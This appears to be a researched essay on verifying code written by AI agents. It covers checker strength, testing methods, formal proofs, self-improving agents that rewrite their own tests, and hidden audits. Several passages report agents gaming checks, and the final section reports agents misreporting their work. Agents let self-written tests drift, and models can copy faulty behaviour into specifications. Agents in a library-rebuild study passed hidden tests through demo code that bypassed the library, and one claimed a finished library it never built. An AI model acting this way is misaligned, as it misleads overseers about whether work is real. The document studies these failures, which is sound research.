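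The fresh context doesn't account for all of the gain from 85.1% to 95.4%, because the verifier also saw up to six small faulty variants of the program that its tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them. The 90.6% is a fairer measure of a fresh reading alone. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task, so its result doesn't show that diversity is useless. A defect in the researchers' software also kept some of the verifiers' tests from running, but including those tests raises the verifiers' figures by only about one to three points.

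Claude's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a program and its tests share a misreading. The closest evidence comes from five points that Sion and April deliberately left open in one specification. One was whether a search should ignore case for letters outside the basic English alphabet. The session that wrote the program never raised this question. A new session with only the specification raised it in four of five runs, but GPT-5.5 never did. If an agent reports an ambiguity, the person who wrote the request can resolve it, whereas more tests based on the same guess would leave it unresolved.

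### Verification against voting

*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares self-checking with checking by a stronger model more directly, using mathematics problems. Three small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each solved every problem four times. If a model's answers differed, a checker judged whether one solution for each answer was sound, without knowing how many of the four attempts had reached that answer. The checker was either the model that had solved the problem or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (competition problems) and JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exams), and about half were altered versions of the originals.

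| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Check by the same model | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Check by gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect selection | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

With the same instructions, the larger model did better than the vote and the small models did worse, although the loss on JEEBench was not statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues designed a structured check in which the model quotes each fact a solution relies on and marks whether the solution uses it correctly. The larger model did better without this structure, so the form of the check doesn't explain its gain over the vote.

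Self-checking failed because a small model's approval of its own solution did little to raise the odds that the answer was correct, multiplying them by only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. On GSM8K problems set aside for development, answers with three of the four votes were correct 77.8% of the time and answers with one vote 9.7%. A verdict would therefore have to multiply the odds by about 32 to justify choosing a one-vote answer over a three-vote answer. For gpt-oss-120b, the multipliers were 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench.

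The small models often looked at the right fact and still misjudged it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. A model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

The larger model had also helped to select the altered problems, which may have favoured it. On the unaltered problems it still gained 3.8 points over the vote on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH-500 and 2.8 on JEEBench. But it differed from the small models in family and training as well as size, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The researchers also didn't measure how well it would have solved the original problems itself. A team with access to a stronger model could have that model write the program in the first place, and a team already using the strongest model available has no stronger one to check its programs.

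The result also doesn't show that models prefer their own work. The model checked only its own solutions, so a general preference for its own work couldn't have favoured one over another. A fair test would have the same judge assess equally wrong work by itself and by others. The few comparisons of this kind for code found little or no bias towards the judge's own work.

Shared mistakes can look like favouritism. A model that overlooks the 180-degree case when writing a program will probably overlook it again when reviewing one. It will then accept its own faulty program and may well reject another model's program that contains a different mistake, even if it cannot identify which one it wrote. This could also explain why stronger models in the study by Lu and colleagues were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own model family. If so, hiding the author's name or rewriting the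 code in another style would do little to make the check more reliable.

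## What can be checked when the right output is unknown?

A test with a wrong expected output can pass a wrong program, and a second model may get the same output wrong. Some checks avoid this problem because they don't need an expected output. A tester can look for crashes, compare the program with another one, check a rule that every output must satisfy, or prove a property of the code. Most of these methods miss the fault in the meeting-room function that counts end times.

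### Crashes and type errors

The easiest method is to run the program on many inputs and see whether it crashes. Fuzzing automates this with random inputs or random changes to valid ones. A type checker analyzes the code before it runs and reports operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a number to text. The faulty meeting-room function takes a list of times and returns a whole number without crashing, so it passes both checks.

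### Comparison with another program

If the customer already has a booking system and the new function will replace part of it, differential testing would compare their outputs. For two back-to-back meetings, the old system returns 1 and the new function returns 2. The test finds this discrepancy without anyone having to work out the right answer or notice that the rule about end times matters.

The tester still needs an input on which the programs differ. If a computer generates random pairs of meetings within a day, with all times on the hour, about 5% of the pairs are back to back. If the times can fall on any minute, that drops to about 1 in 1,100, and 100 random pairs have only a 9% chance of exposing the fault. The customer's real bookings would be far more likely to expose it, since people tend to book rooms by the hour or half hour. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks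 about verification*, recommends either random inputs or a sample of real traffic for this kind of test. Osmani also advises removing irrelevant differences, such as spacing, and keeping a list of the changes the customer wants.

Differential testing misses any fault shared by the two programs it compares, and a new feature has no older version to compare with. An agent can write a second program itself, but it may well misread the task the same way both times.

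### Properties and related inputs

In property-based testing, the tester writes a statement that must hold for every input, and a software library generates thousands of inputs to look for one that violates it. Osmani lists some statements that apply to many programs. For example, decoding encoded data should return the original, and running a data migration twice should have the same effect as running it once.

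An agent can check that the number of rooms is never negative, never exceeds the number of meetings, and never falls when a meeting is added, but the faulty function passes all three checks. Another common check is to compare a fast program's results with those of a slow, simple one, but if the agent writes the slow one from the same reading of the rule, both will count end times. Osmani argues that generated inputs are a good check on agents because they don't reflect the bias of the agent that wrote the code. This is true of the inputs, but the agent still chooses the properties to test.

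Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998, compares a program's outputs for related inputs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to 100 digits, but sin(π − x) must equal sin x, so a program that gives different values for the two is wrong. Matching values don't prove the program correct, since one that always returned 0 would also pass. The table applies four such relations to the meeting-room function.

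| Original list | Change | What must happen | Right program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10, 10–11 | shuffle the list | same answer | 1, then 1 | 2, then 2 |
| 9–10, 10–11 | move every meeting an hour later | same answer | 1, then 1 | 2, then 2 |
| 9–10, 10–11 | enter every meeting twice | answer doubles | 1, then 2 | 2, then 4 |
| 9–11 | cut the meeting in two at 10 | same answer | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 |

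The faulty function passes the first three rows because it consistently and correctly solves a different problem. It computes how many rooms are needed if a meeting still occupies its room at the moment it ends. If a relation holds for both problems, checking it can't distinguish the faulty function from a correct one, however many inputs the tester tries.

Shuffling the list is better at catching programs with muddled logic. Suppose another program should sort the meetings but doesn't. It goes through them in the order given and frees the rooms of meetings that have ended by the time the current one starts. For 9–12, 10–11 and 13–14, it correctly returns 2. When 13–14 is moved to the front, it returns 3. The order of the list doesn't affect how many rooms are needed, so the program must be wrong on at least one of the two lists.

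Cutting a meeting in two does expose the end-time fault, because the halves are back to back. But to trust this relation, a tester has to know that a meeting frees its room at its end time. A model that treats the room as still occupied at that time would predict that the cut requires a second room, so it would probably either never propose the relation or dismiss the failure as a mistake in the test.

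### Checking an answer without recomputing it

For some problems, it is much easier to check an answer than to find it. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built a theory on this in their 1989 paper *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Let $f$ be the function that a program $P$ is supposed to compute. A program checker receives an input $x$ and a number $k$, may run $P$ on $x$ and on other inputs, and must meet two conditions:

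- If $P$ is right on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
- If $P(x) \neq f(x)$, the checker rejects with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong elsewhere, the checker may return either verdict. It checks one output at a time, so it can run alongside the program in daily use and doesn't have to establish that the program is right in general.

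Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take much less time than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time spent running $P$. The checker therefore can't solve the problem again itself. It has to work differently from the program, so the two are less likely to contain the same mistake.

The best-known example is older than the theory. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check a matrix product. Multiplying two n × n matrices $A$ and $B$ by the school method takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product $C$, toss a coin for each entry of a vector $r$, making it 0 or 1, and test whether

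$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Computing $Br$ first avoids multiplying two matrices. The check then needs only three matrix-vector products, each taking about n² steps.

Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1, 0)$, both sides of the equation are (19, 43), so the wrong product passes. With $r = (0, 1)$, the left side is (22, 50) and the right side (22, 51), which exposes the error. The vector (1, 1) also exposes it, while (0, 0) does not, so the check catches this error half the time.

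It never does worse than that. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $D = AB - C$ has some entry $d \neq 0$, say in row $i$ and column $j$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ is then

$$d\,r_j + (\text{terms that don't involve } r_j).$$

This value can be zero for at most one of $r_j = 0$ and $r_j = 1$, whatever the other coin tosses were. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion for the multiplication. A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic, but with rounded numbers the tester has to allow a small difference.

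Some checkers get their evidence from the program itself. Blum and Kannan describe one for programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Suppose the program reports that networks G and H are different. The checker picks one of them at random, shuffles its node names, and gives the program only the renamed network and G to compare. If G and H are different, a correct program will report a match exactly when the checker picked G. If they are the same, the renamed network contains no information about which one was picked, so the program's answer will be inconsistent with its first report half the time, and repeating the test will almost certainly reveal the error.

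Researchers know of such checkers only for certain well-defined problems. The meeting-room function would be easier to check if it returned evidence with each answer, namely a timetable that fits the meetings into that many rooms and a time when that many meetings are under way. For the back-to-back meetings, the faulty function would answer 2 and name 10 o'clock. A checker that applies the rule correctly would count only one meeting under way at 10 and reject the answer, but a checker written from the agent's reading would count two and accept it.

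### Proof against a written specification

To prove a program correct, someone first writes a formal specification, with a precondition that describes the legal inputs and a postcondition that describes the right output. They usually also have to write an invariant for each loop, which is a statement that remains true on every pass. A tool turns the code and these statements into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove them.

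| Postcondition | Right program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| the largest number of meetings with $s_i \le t < e_i$ | can be proved | cannot be proved |
| the largest number of meetings with $s_i \le t \le e_i$ | cannot be proved | can be proved |
| a number between 0 and the number of meetings | can be proved | can be proved |

A proof exposes the fault only if the formal specification states the end-time rule correctly. If a model writes both the program and the specification from the same misreading, they will match and the proof check will pass despite the error.

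Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems, of which 500 were correct and 903 were faulty. Three models, with their reasoning mode switched off, wrote a formal specification for each program from the problem description and the code. They were not told whether the program was correct. The verification tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. The table's percentages of faulty programs that were proved to meet their specifications were calculated from the paper's counts.

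| Model | Correct programs proved | Faulty programs proved | Faulty programs with a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 26.0% |

With GPT-5.5, a successful proof multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 7, and with GPT-5.4-mini by only 1.6. A proof is conclusive only if the specification is right. Across the three models, 185 proofs succeeded for faulty programs. In 111 of these cases, the program's wrong behaviour had been copied into the specification, and in the other 74 the specification was too weak to rule it out.

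The models also completed proofs for more of the correct programs when they did not see the problem description (22.7% on average, compared with 18.5% when they did). One problem is to count the cells in a shape that is defined step by step. When GPT-5.5 had only the code, it copied the program's formula, $2n(n-1)+1$, into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also had the description, it wrote a definition that followed the problem's steps. This specification was closer to the request, but the solver couldn't finish the proof. An agent that gets credit for completed proofs would have a reason to prefer the copied formula.

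The figures for faithful specifications are probably too low, especially for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications automatically by running them on up to 40 test cases. When people examined 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications, they judged 15 to be faithful, while the automatic method identified 7. Many of the others were too complicated for it to classify.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in the language of Rocq, a program that checks proofs. A good specification should accept right outputs and exclude wrong ones. For each problem, a model had to prove that the specification accepted each of about 756 right outputs, and the specification failed if a model could prove that it also accepted any of ten wrong outputs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview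 did best, with 46 successful specifications (28%), while DeepSeek-V3.1 had two.

But when the researchers tried the proving step on specifications that experts wrote by hand, the best model completed it for only 50 of the 164. By that standard, 46 is a good result, and the low scores reflect difficulty with proving as much as difficulty with writing specifications. The models had also seen a correct program for each problem, which an agent with a new request would not have.

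Proving some properties has since become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company worked with the verification firm Theorem to have Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used software. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A computer can check formal proofs, so nobody has to read every line, but people do have to read the statements they prove.

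EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 small programs, which feed data to the libraries, exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. This is a large advance over fuzzing, which could only sample those inputs, and the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs avoid the specification problem because hardly any program is supposed to crash. However, a meeting-room function that counts end times could pass the same kind of proof even if its output were wrong.

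Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that cause wrong behaviour without a crash. The simplest methods worked best. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, identifies these as reviewing the source code and attempting an informal proof, where each failed step points to a possible bug. The designers of the Rust programming language promise that code written in its safe subset never touches invalid memory. Asked to prove this, Claude instead produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that anyone can run, which reads memory after the computer has freed it. Because the promise came from Rust's designers, Claude didn't have to guess what correct behaviour was.

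Informal reasoning did better than formal proofs in the experiment by Wang and colleagues too. They tried HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in a program and then judges whether the program meets the request. Using this method on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 14. Its formal proofs accepted a slightly smaller share of the faulty programs but failed for three quarters of the correct ones.

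### What agents do with these techniques

Luu (2026), in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, tested whether asking an agent to use these methods helps. The study gave GPT-5.6 Sol 26 versions of a prompt to implement Zstd, a widely used compression format, in Rust. One version added no instructions about testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use Lean 4". Each version ran 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at very high effort, and a run succeeded if the program passed all the hidden tests.

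No technique stood out, and the prompt without instructions did well above average. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, scored slightly higher, which suggests that chance affects the ranking considerably. With 80 runs, a prompt with a true success rate of 50% can easily score anywhere from 39% to 61%. Results were similar with 40 runs per prompt on IMAP, a protocol for reading email.

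The agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token use of the technique. None of the 160 runs with the differential testing prompt produced two full implementations to compare. Some agents wrote a small part of the program twice, in the same way and with the same bug. Agents using Verus, a tool for proving that Rust code meets its specification, tended to prove simple arithmetic facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. In one proof, the agent assumed that three numbers lay within certain limits and then concluded the same thing.

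Fuzzing, by contrast, failed because agents rarely used it properly. They usually sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid before reaching any interesting code. In 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, the agent generated random inputs with a valid structure, and 5 of those runs found real bugs.

Agents were fairly good at identifying the risky parts of the format, but some of their tests of those parts couldn't reveal mistakes. Zstd reads some data in the reverse of the order in which it was written. Agents recognized this as a likely source of mistakes, but several tested it with data that reads the same in both directions, so a program that got the order wrong still passed. Another feature splits data into four streams, and agents often tested it with four identical ones, which can't reveal whether the program has swapped two of them.

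The highest score went to a short set of instructions that Luu wrote and tested alongside the 26 prompts. It told the agent to think of plausible misreadings of each risky part and find an input on which they would give different results. For the meeting-room function, that input would be a pair of back-to-back meetings. Luu gives the result little weight because the agents ignored some of the instructions, and with so many conditions, one may score highest by luck. Agents did worse when they had a separate agent review the finished code, though they may have done this mainly when the work was already going badly.

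The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how good the techniques are. It shows that naming a technique is not enough to make this model use it well. It also tested only one model, on tasks with detailed written standards, and the agents had no older Zstd program to compare theirs with, so they could not use differential testing in its most useful form.

Anthropic gives a more favourable account of how its own team works, though it is describing its own product. Osmani reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The article recommends property tests and differential tests, but puts end-to-end tests first. These run the whole application as a user would, for instance by putting an item in a basket and paying for it. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes a similar built-in command,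 which builds and runs the application and observes the change. Such tests are good at catching features that don't work at all. In a booking application, an end-to-end test would catch the end-time fault only if the person who wrote it knew that back-to-back meetings can share a room.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, summarises the team's review process. Claude runs the tests, and another session reviews the change without seeing the earlier conversation. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding before the system reports it. Changes also need to pass a security review and a set of automatic tests. From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%.

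That is encouraging, but a team only undoes a change when somebody notices a problem, so the figure misses undetected faults. Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 5, in July, and better code may account for part of the improvement. paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The count comes from one developer, and another session of Claude might have found some of those bugs too.

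## What happens when an agent controls both program and test?

Most of the experiments so far used one program and one set of tests. An agent that works alone for many rounds can rewrite both, so each new version only has to pass the tests that come with it. If the tests gradually stop checking what the program is meant to do, the agent may see every test pass while the program gets worse.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

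In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this with five Atari games. Each run began with a few tests and a weak game-playing program that chose its moves by ordinary rules. Over ten rounds, a language model could rewrite both. It saw the results of its own tests but never the real score, which the researchers measured over 30 complete games.

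Seven models each wrote programs for five games, along with the tests for those programs. All 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own agent's final tests, and GPT-5.5's five all scored 1.00. Yet in the games themselves, 15 of the 35 scored below random play. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, a submarine game, scored 0, while random play averages 68.

The count of 15 slightly overstates the problem. Six of these are Pong programs that lost every point, scoring −21.0, which is barely below the random-play average of −20.7. The other nine include some clear failures, such as the Qwen3.6-Plus programs that scored 0 in three games with self-scores of 0.92 to 0.96. A self-score is usually the share of the agent's own tests that pass, so it doesn't predict the game score. For example, a program that never wins a point can pass a test that only checks for legal moves.

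Some agents never found a useful program, and others found one but later replaced it with a worse one. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Nearly all of its own tests passed throughout, so the agent had no reason from those results to keep the better versions.

### Stricter rules and a hidden audit

Guo and colleagues tried several ways to stop this. One rule allowed the agent to make its tests stricter but never weaker. Another required each program to beat a trivial player. A third method used the agent's own tests to decide whether a new version replaced the old one. The last two columns of the table show results with a hidden audit, first with only a verdict and then with its scores revealed. The figures are average Breakout scores over three runs.

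| Model | No rule | Tests only get stricter | Must beat a trivial player | Own tests decide | Hidden audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
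| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The first two rules lowered the score for four of the six models. A stricter test suite can still miss relevant cases. An agent could add fifty tests with separate or overlapping meetings to its meeting-room suite, and the suite might still contain no back-to-back meetings. The agent's program would also easily beat one that always returns 0. Neither rule compares the new program with the one it replaces.

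The hidden audit makes that comparison. The old and new programs both play a fixed set of games that the agent can't see. If the old program averages $b$ and the new one $c$, the audit accepts the new one when

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\, \rho\,|b|).$$

The subtracted term allows for bad luck. With invented values of $\delta_{\min} = 1$ and $\rho = 10\%$, a new program can replace one that averages 20 if it averages at least 18. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change. After a rejection, the old program and its tests stay in place. Small losses can still add up, because each version only has to come close to the last accepted one. With these values, the score could fall from 20 to 18 and then to 16.2 without a rejection.

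The audit raised the average for all six models, although individual runs varied a lot. Doubao's three runs with the audit differed by up to 52 points.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from using an outside check, because the runs in the table didn't all try the same number of new versions. In a smaller comparison that held this number equal, four models averaged 7.7 with no rule, 13.9 when their own tests decided, and 15.4 with the audit. So about 80% of the improvement came from keeping the old version unless the agent's own tests favoured the new one. All three arrangements reached similar peaks, but the runs with no rule then lost 6.9 points by the end, while the other two lost about half a point. In the main experiment, however, letting the agent's own tests decide didn't help on average. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 with this arrangement in the main experiment and 19.9 in the smaller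 comparison, and with so few runs it is hard to say which figure is more typical.

An audit can only protect a good program that the agent has already written. On three other games, it raised the score in 9 of 12 comparisons and lowered it slightly in one. The remaining two were Pong programs that lost every point with or without the audit. The audit can also be wrong. In a longer DeepSeek run, it accepted a version that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later versions, so the real score stayed at 13.8.

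### Conditions the agents couldn't see

The final evaluation also changed how the games behaved, in ways the agents weren't told about. One change was "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of making the one the program chose. An agent's tests might therefore have been accurate for the game it knew. Sion and April's formula has a separate term, W, for assumptions about the environment, and here the agents had the wrong W.

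This is a serious objection. Repeated moves hardly affect random play but may badly hurt a program that times its moves carefully, so the comparison with random play is harsher than it looks. Even DeepSeek's fall from 17.6 to 7.5 could have come from an edit that improved the program's play in the ordinary game and worsened it in the altered one. The altered conditions may also explain part of the audit's success, because if the audit was run under them, it used information that the agents' tests lacked.

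Sticky actions probably don't explain everything, though. A program that follows the ball in Pong should still win some points when a few of its moves repeat, but the programs from six of the seven models won none. Scoring every program on the ordinary game as well would show how much the altered conditions matter. The experiment is better evidence that self-written tests don't predict performance under new conditions than that agents test badly under familiar ones. Performance under new conditions still matters, because real software often runs under conditions its author never tried.

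### How much should a hidden check reveal?

When the audit also revealed its scores, the average across the six models fell from 21.5 to 15.4. No model did better with the scores, but Doubao alone accounts for about 60% of the drop.

One reason to withhold scores is that repeated scoring can reveal a hidden test's answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where people submit answers repeatedly and see their score on a hidden set. Suppose the set has 100 yes/no questions. A competitor can submit random answers, then change one at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After about 100 submissions, the competitor has every answer right without learning anything about the subject. Blum and Hardt's method shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of five questions, changing one answer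 in the best submission doesn't change the displayed score.

Ten accept-or-reject verdicts can form at most 2^10, or 1,024, different sequences, which limits how closely an agent can fit its program to the audit. But ten rounds are also too few for an agent to learn much from exact scores, so the scores may have misled the agents in some other way, or the difference may partly be chance.

Cuadron and Gupta tested a similarly brief message on ordinary software. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the earlier requests. Without feedback, the final code passed all the hidden tests in 51% of chains on average. This rose to 59% when the agent received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair the code. Restarting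 on the same code without the message didn't help. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which working behaviour broke by 3 to 9 percentage points.

The message can help even if it is sometimes wrong. In a test with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the gain.

In this experiment, telling the agent once which tests failed helped as much as about three rounds of rejections without details. This is consistent with the Breakout results because Cuadron and Gupta used the same hidden tests for feedback and the final score, so fitting the code to those tests could only raise the score. In the Atari experiment, the final evaluation was separate from the audit.

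### A limit on internal evidence

Guo and colleagues also derive a limit for any gate, meaning any rule for accepting or rejecting changes, that uses only what the agent can see. This evidence includes the code, the tests and their results. Call a change bad if it makes the program worse and good otherwise. Whatever the gate does, it accepts on some set $A$ of possible evidence and rejects on the rest. Its two error rates are

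$$\text{false rejection} = 1 - P_{\text{good}}(A), \qquad \text{false acceptance} = P_{\text{bad}}(A),$$

where $P_{\text{good}}(A)$ is the chance that a good change produces evidence in $A$, and $P_{\text{bad}}(A)$ is the same for a bad change. Adding them gives

$$1 - \bigl[P_{\text{good}}(A) - P_{\text{bad}}(A)\bigr] \;\ge\; 1 - d.$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of evidence. It is 0 if good and bad changes produce each piece of evidence equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same evidence.

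If $d$ is 0.3, the two error rates sum to at least 70%, so at least one of them is 35% or more. Suppose all of an agent's tests pass after 95% of good changes and 65% of bad ones, and the agent has no other evidence. A gate that accepts when all the tests pass rejects 5% of good changes and accepts 65% of bad ones, for a total of 70%. Accepting everything rejects no good changes but accepts every bad one, for a total of 100%. No other rule gets the total below 70%. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents this standard inequality as part of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Thinking longer about the same evidence can't increase $d$, but a new test can, if good and bad changes tend to give different results on it.

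The limit leaves open how large $d$ is, so it doesn't show that internal evidence is weak. Measured error rates give only a lower bound on $d$. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, Claude Opus 5.5's two error rates sum to about 85%, so $d$ was at least 0.15, but a better reviewer might have got much more out of the same evidence. On the harder contest programs in USACO-Judge, GPT-5.5's two error rates sum to only about 24%, so $d$ was at least 0.76 even without outside tests.

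If the specification is precise and the agent knows how the environment behaves, the program and the specification together determine whether the program is correct. Then $d$ is 1 and the limit rules nothing out, although the agent may still misjudge the program. The limit matters when the agent is missing a fact, such as the sticky actions or what the requester had in mind. The limit doesn't show that a hidden audit is the only remedy, or the smallest one that would work. An outside signal helps only if it separates good changes from bad ones.

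### What running the code can't settle

Menet and colleagues, who also analysed rules for choosing among attempts, derive a related limit for ambiguous requests. They consider a model that writes a program and tests, runs them, reads the results and tries again. Running the code shows how the environment behaves, for example which arguments a library function accepts. It can't show what the user meant. Over $T$ rounds, the expected total shortfall compared with the ideal solution is at most

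$$\beta\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T} + T\Delta.$$

The first term covers what the model can learn by running code. $\beta$ depends on how many programs and tests it could write, and $\Gamma_T$ on how uncertain it is about their results. Dividing by $T$ gives the average shortfall per round, $\beta\sqrt{\Gamma_T/T} + \Delta$. If $\Gamma_T$ levels off, running 100 times as many rounds reduces the first term to a tenth of its size. The second term, $\Delta$, comes from the ambiguity and does not shrink with more rounds.

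Suppose a request for the meeting-room function leaves out the rule about end times, and 70% of the people who write such a request want back-to-back meetings to share a room. The proof assumes that the model picks each solution with the probability that it is right, a strategy called Thompson sampling. The model then chooses the common reading 70% of the time and is right in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of cases, so $\Delta$ is 0.42. Always choosing the common reading would make it right 70% of the time. Running more tests wouldn't improve on that, but asking the user one question would show which reading is right.

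An agent can try to work out when to ask the user. In the example, 58% is also the chance that two programs written in this way behave the same. Menet and colleagues therefore estimate $\Delta$ from how often the model's most recent programs behave differently, and suggest asking when the estimate is high. They compared the estimates with the gap between the model's final success rates with feedback from the benchmark's tests and with feedback from its own tests. For Qwen3-235B, the estimate was 27% on the harder BigCodeBench tasks, where the gap was 31 points, and 12% on quantum programming tasks, where the gap was 16 points. They did not test whether asking would help.

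Like other methods based on agreement, this one fails if the model interprets an ambiguous request the same way every time, because the estimate is then 0 and the agent never asks for clarification.

The measured gap also reflects factors other than ambiguity, such as the quality of a model's tests. The gap was about zero for Qwen3-235B on LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests on the same three sets of tasks, mainly because they wrote worse tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap was only about 5 points for MiniMax-M2.7, which suggests that many real bug reports contain enough information.

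Examples seem to help. When Menet and colleagues added a description of the official tests, with sample inputs and outputs, to the quantum programming tasks, Qwen3-235B's improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. A user who answers an agent's question with one example of the right output would supply the same kind of information.

### Passing the tests without building the library

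A complete specification and sound outside tests don't guarantee that the agent builds what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components. The original uses the web framework React, and the new version had to be a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The original code served as the specification, so the intended behaviour was unambiguous.

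The researchers had 222 hidden tests that operated the table in a browser, for example by clicking headers and dragging column edges. The tests ran on a demo application, because a library does nothing until an application uses it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did three runs without the tests and six with them. In three of those six, the instructions described the tests as a development aid and warned against treating them as the goal. The other three used looser instructions without this warning. The agents could see the tests' names and results, but not their code.

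| Setting | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Runs with dead or missing library parts, Claude | Runs with dead or missing library parts, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tests | 165–189 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| tests, with the warning | 222 | 161–222 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| tests, looser instructions | 222 | 221–222 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries. They wrote their own tests, but these didn't operate the table as a user would. One agent considered a browser test but decided against it because its existing tests covered the logic. Its library failed 33 of the hidden tests.

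With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT run that never used the tests, scored 161. Ma and colleagues then checked whether each run's demo used its library for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation, which made 48 parts across the 12 runs. In 12 cases, the library contained the part but the demo used its own copy. In another 8, the library had no working version. To confirm that the demos didn't use the 12 duplicated library parts, the researchers disabled each one, and the test results didn't change. When they disabled column resizing in a library that the demo did use, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed.

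The agents didn't mention any of this in their reports. In one run, a GPT agent reported that sorting, selection and resizing were finished and that all 222 tests passed. It had put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines and built no library.

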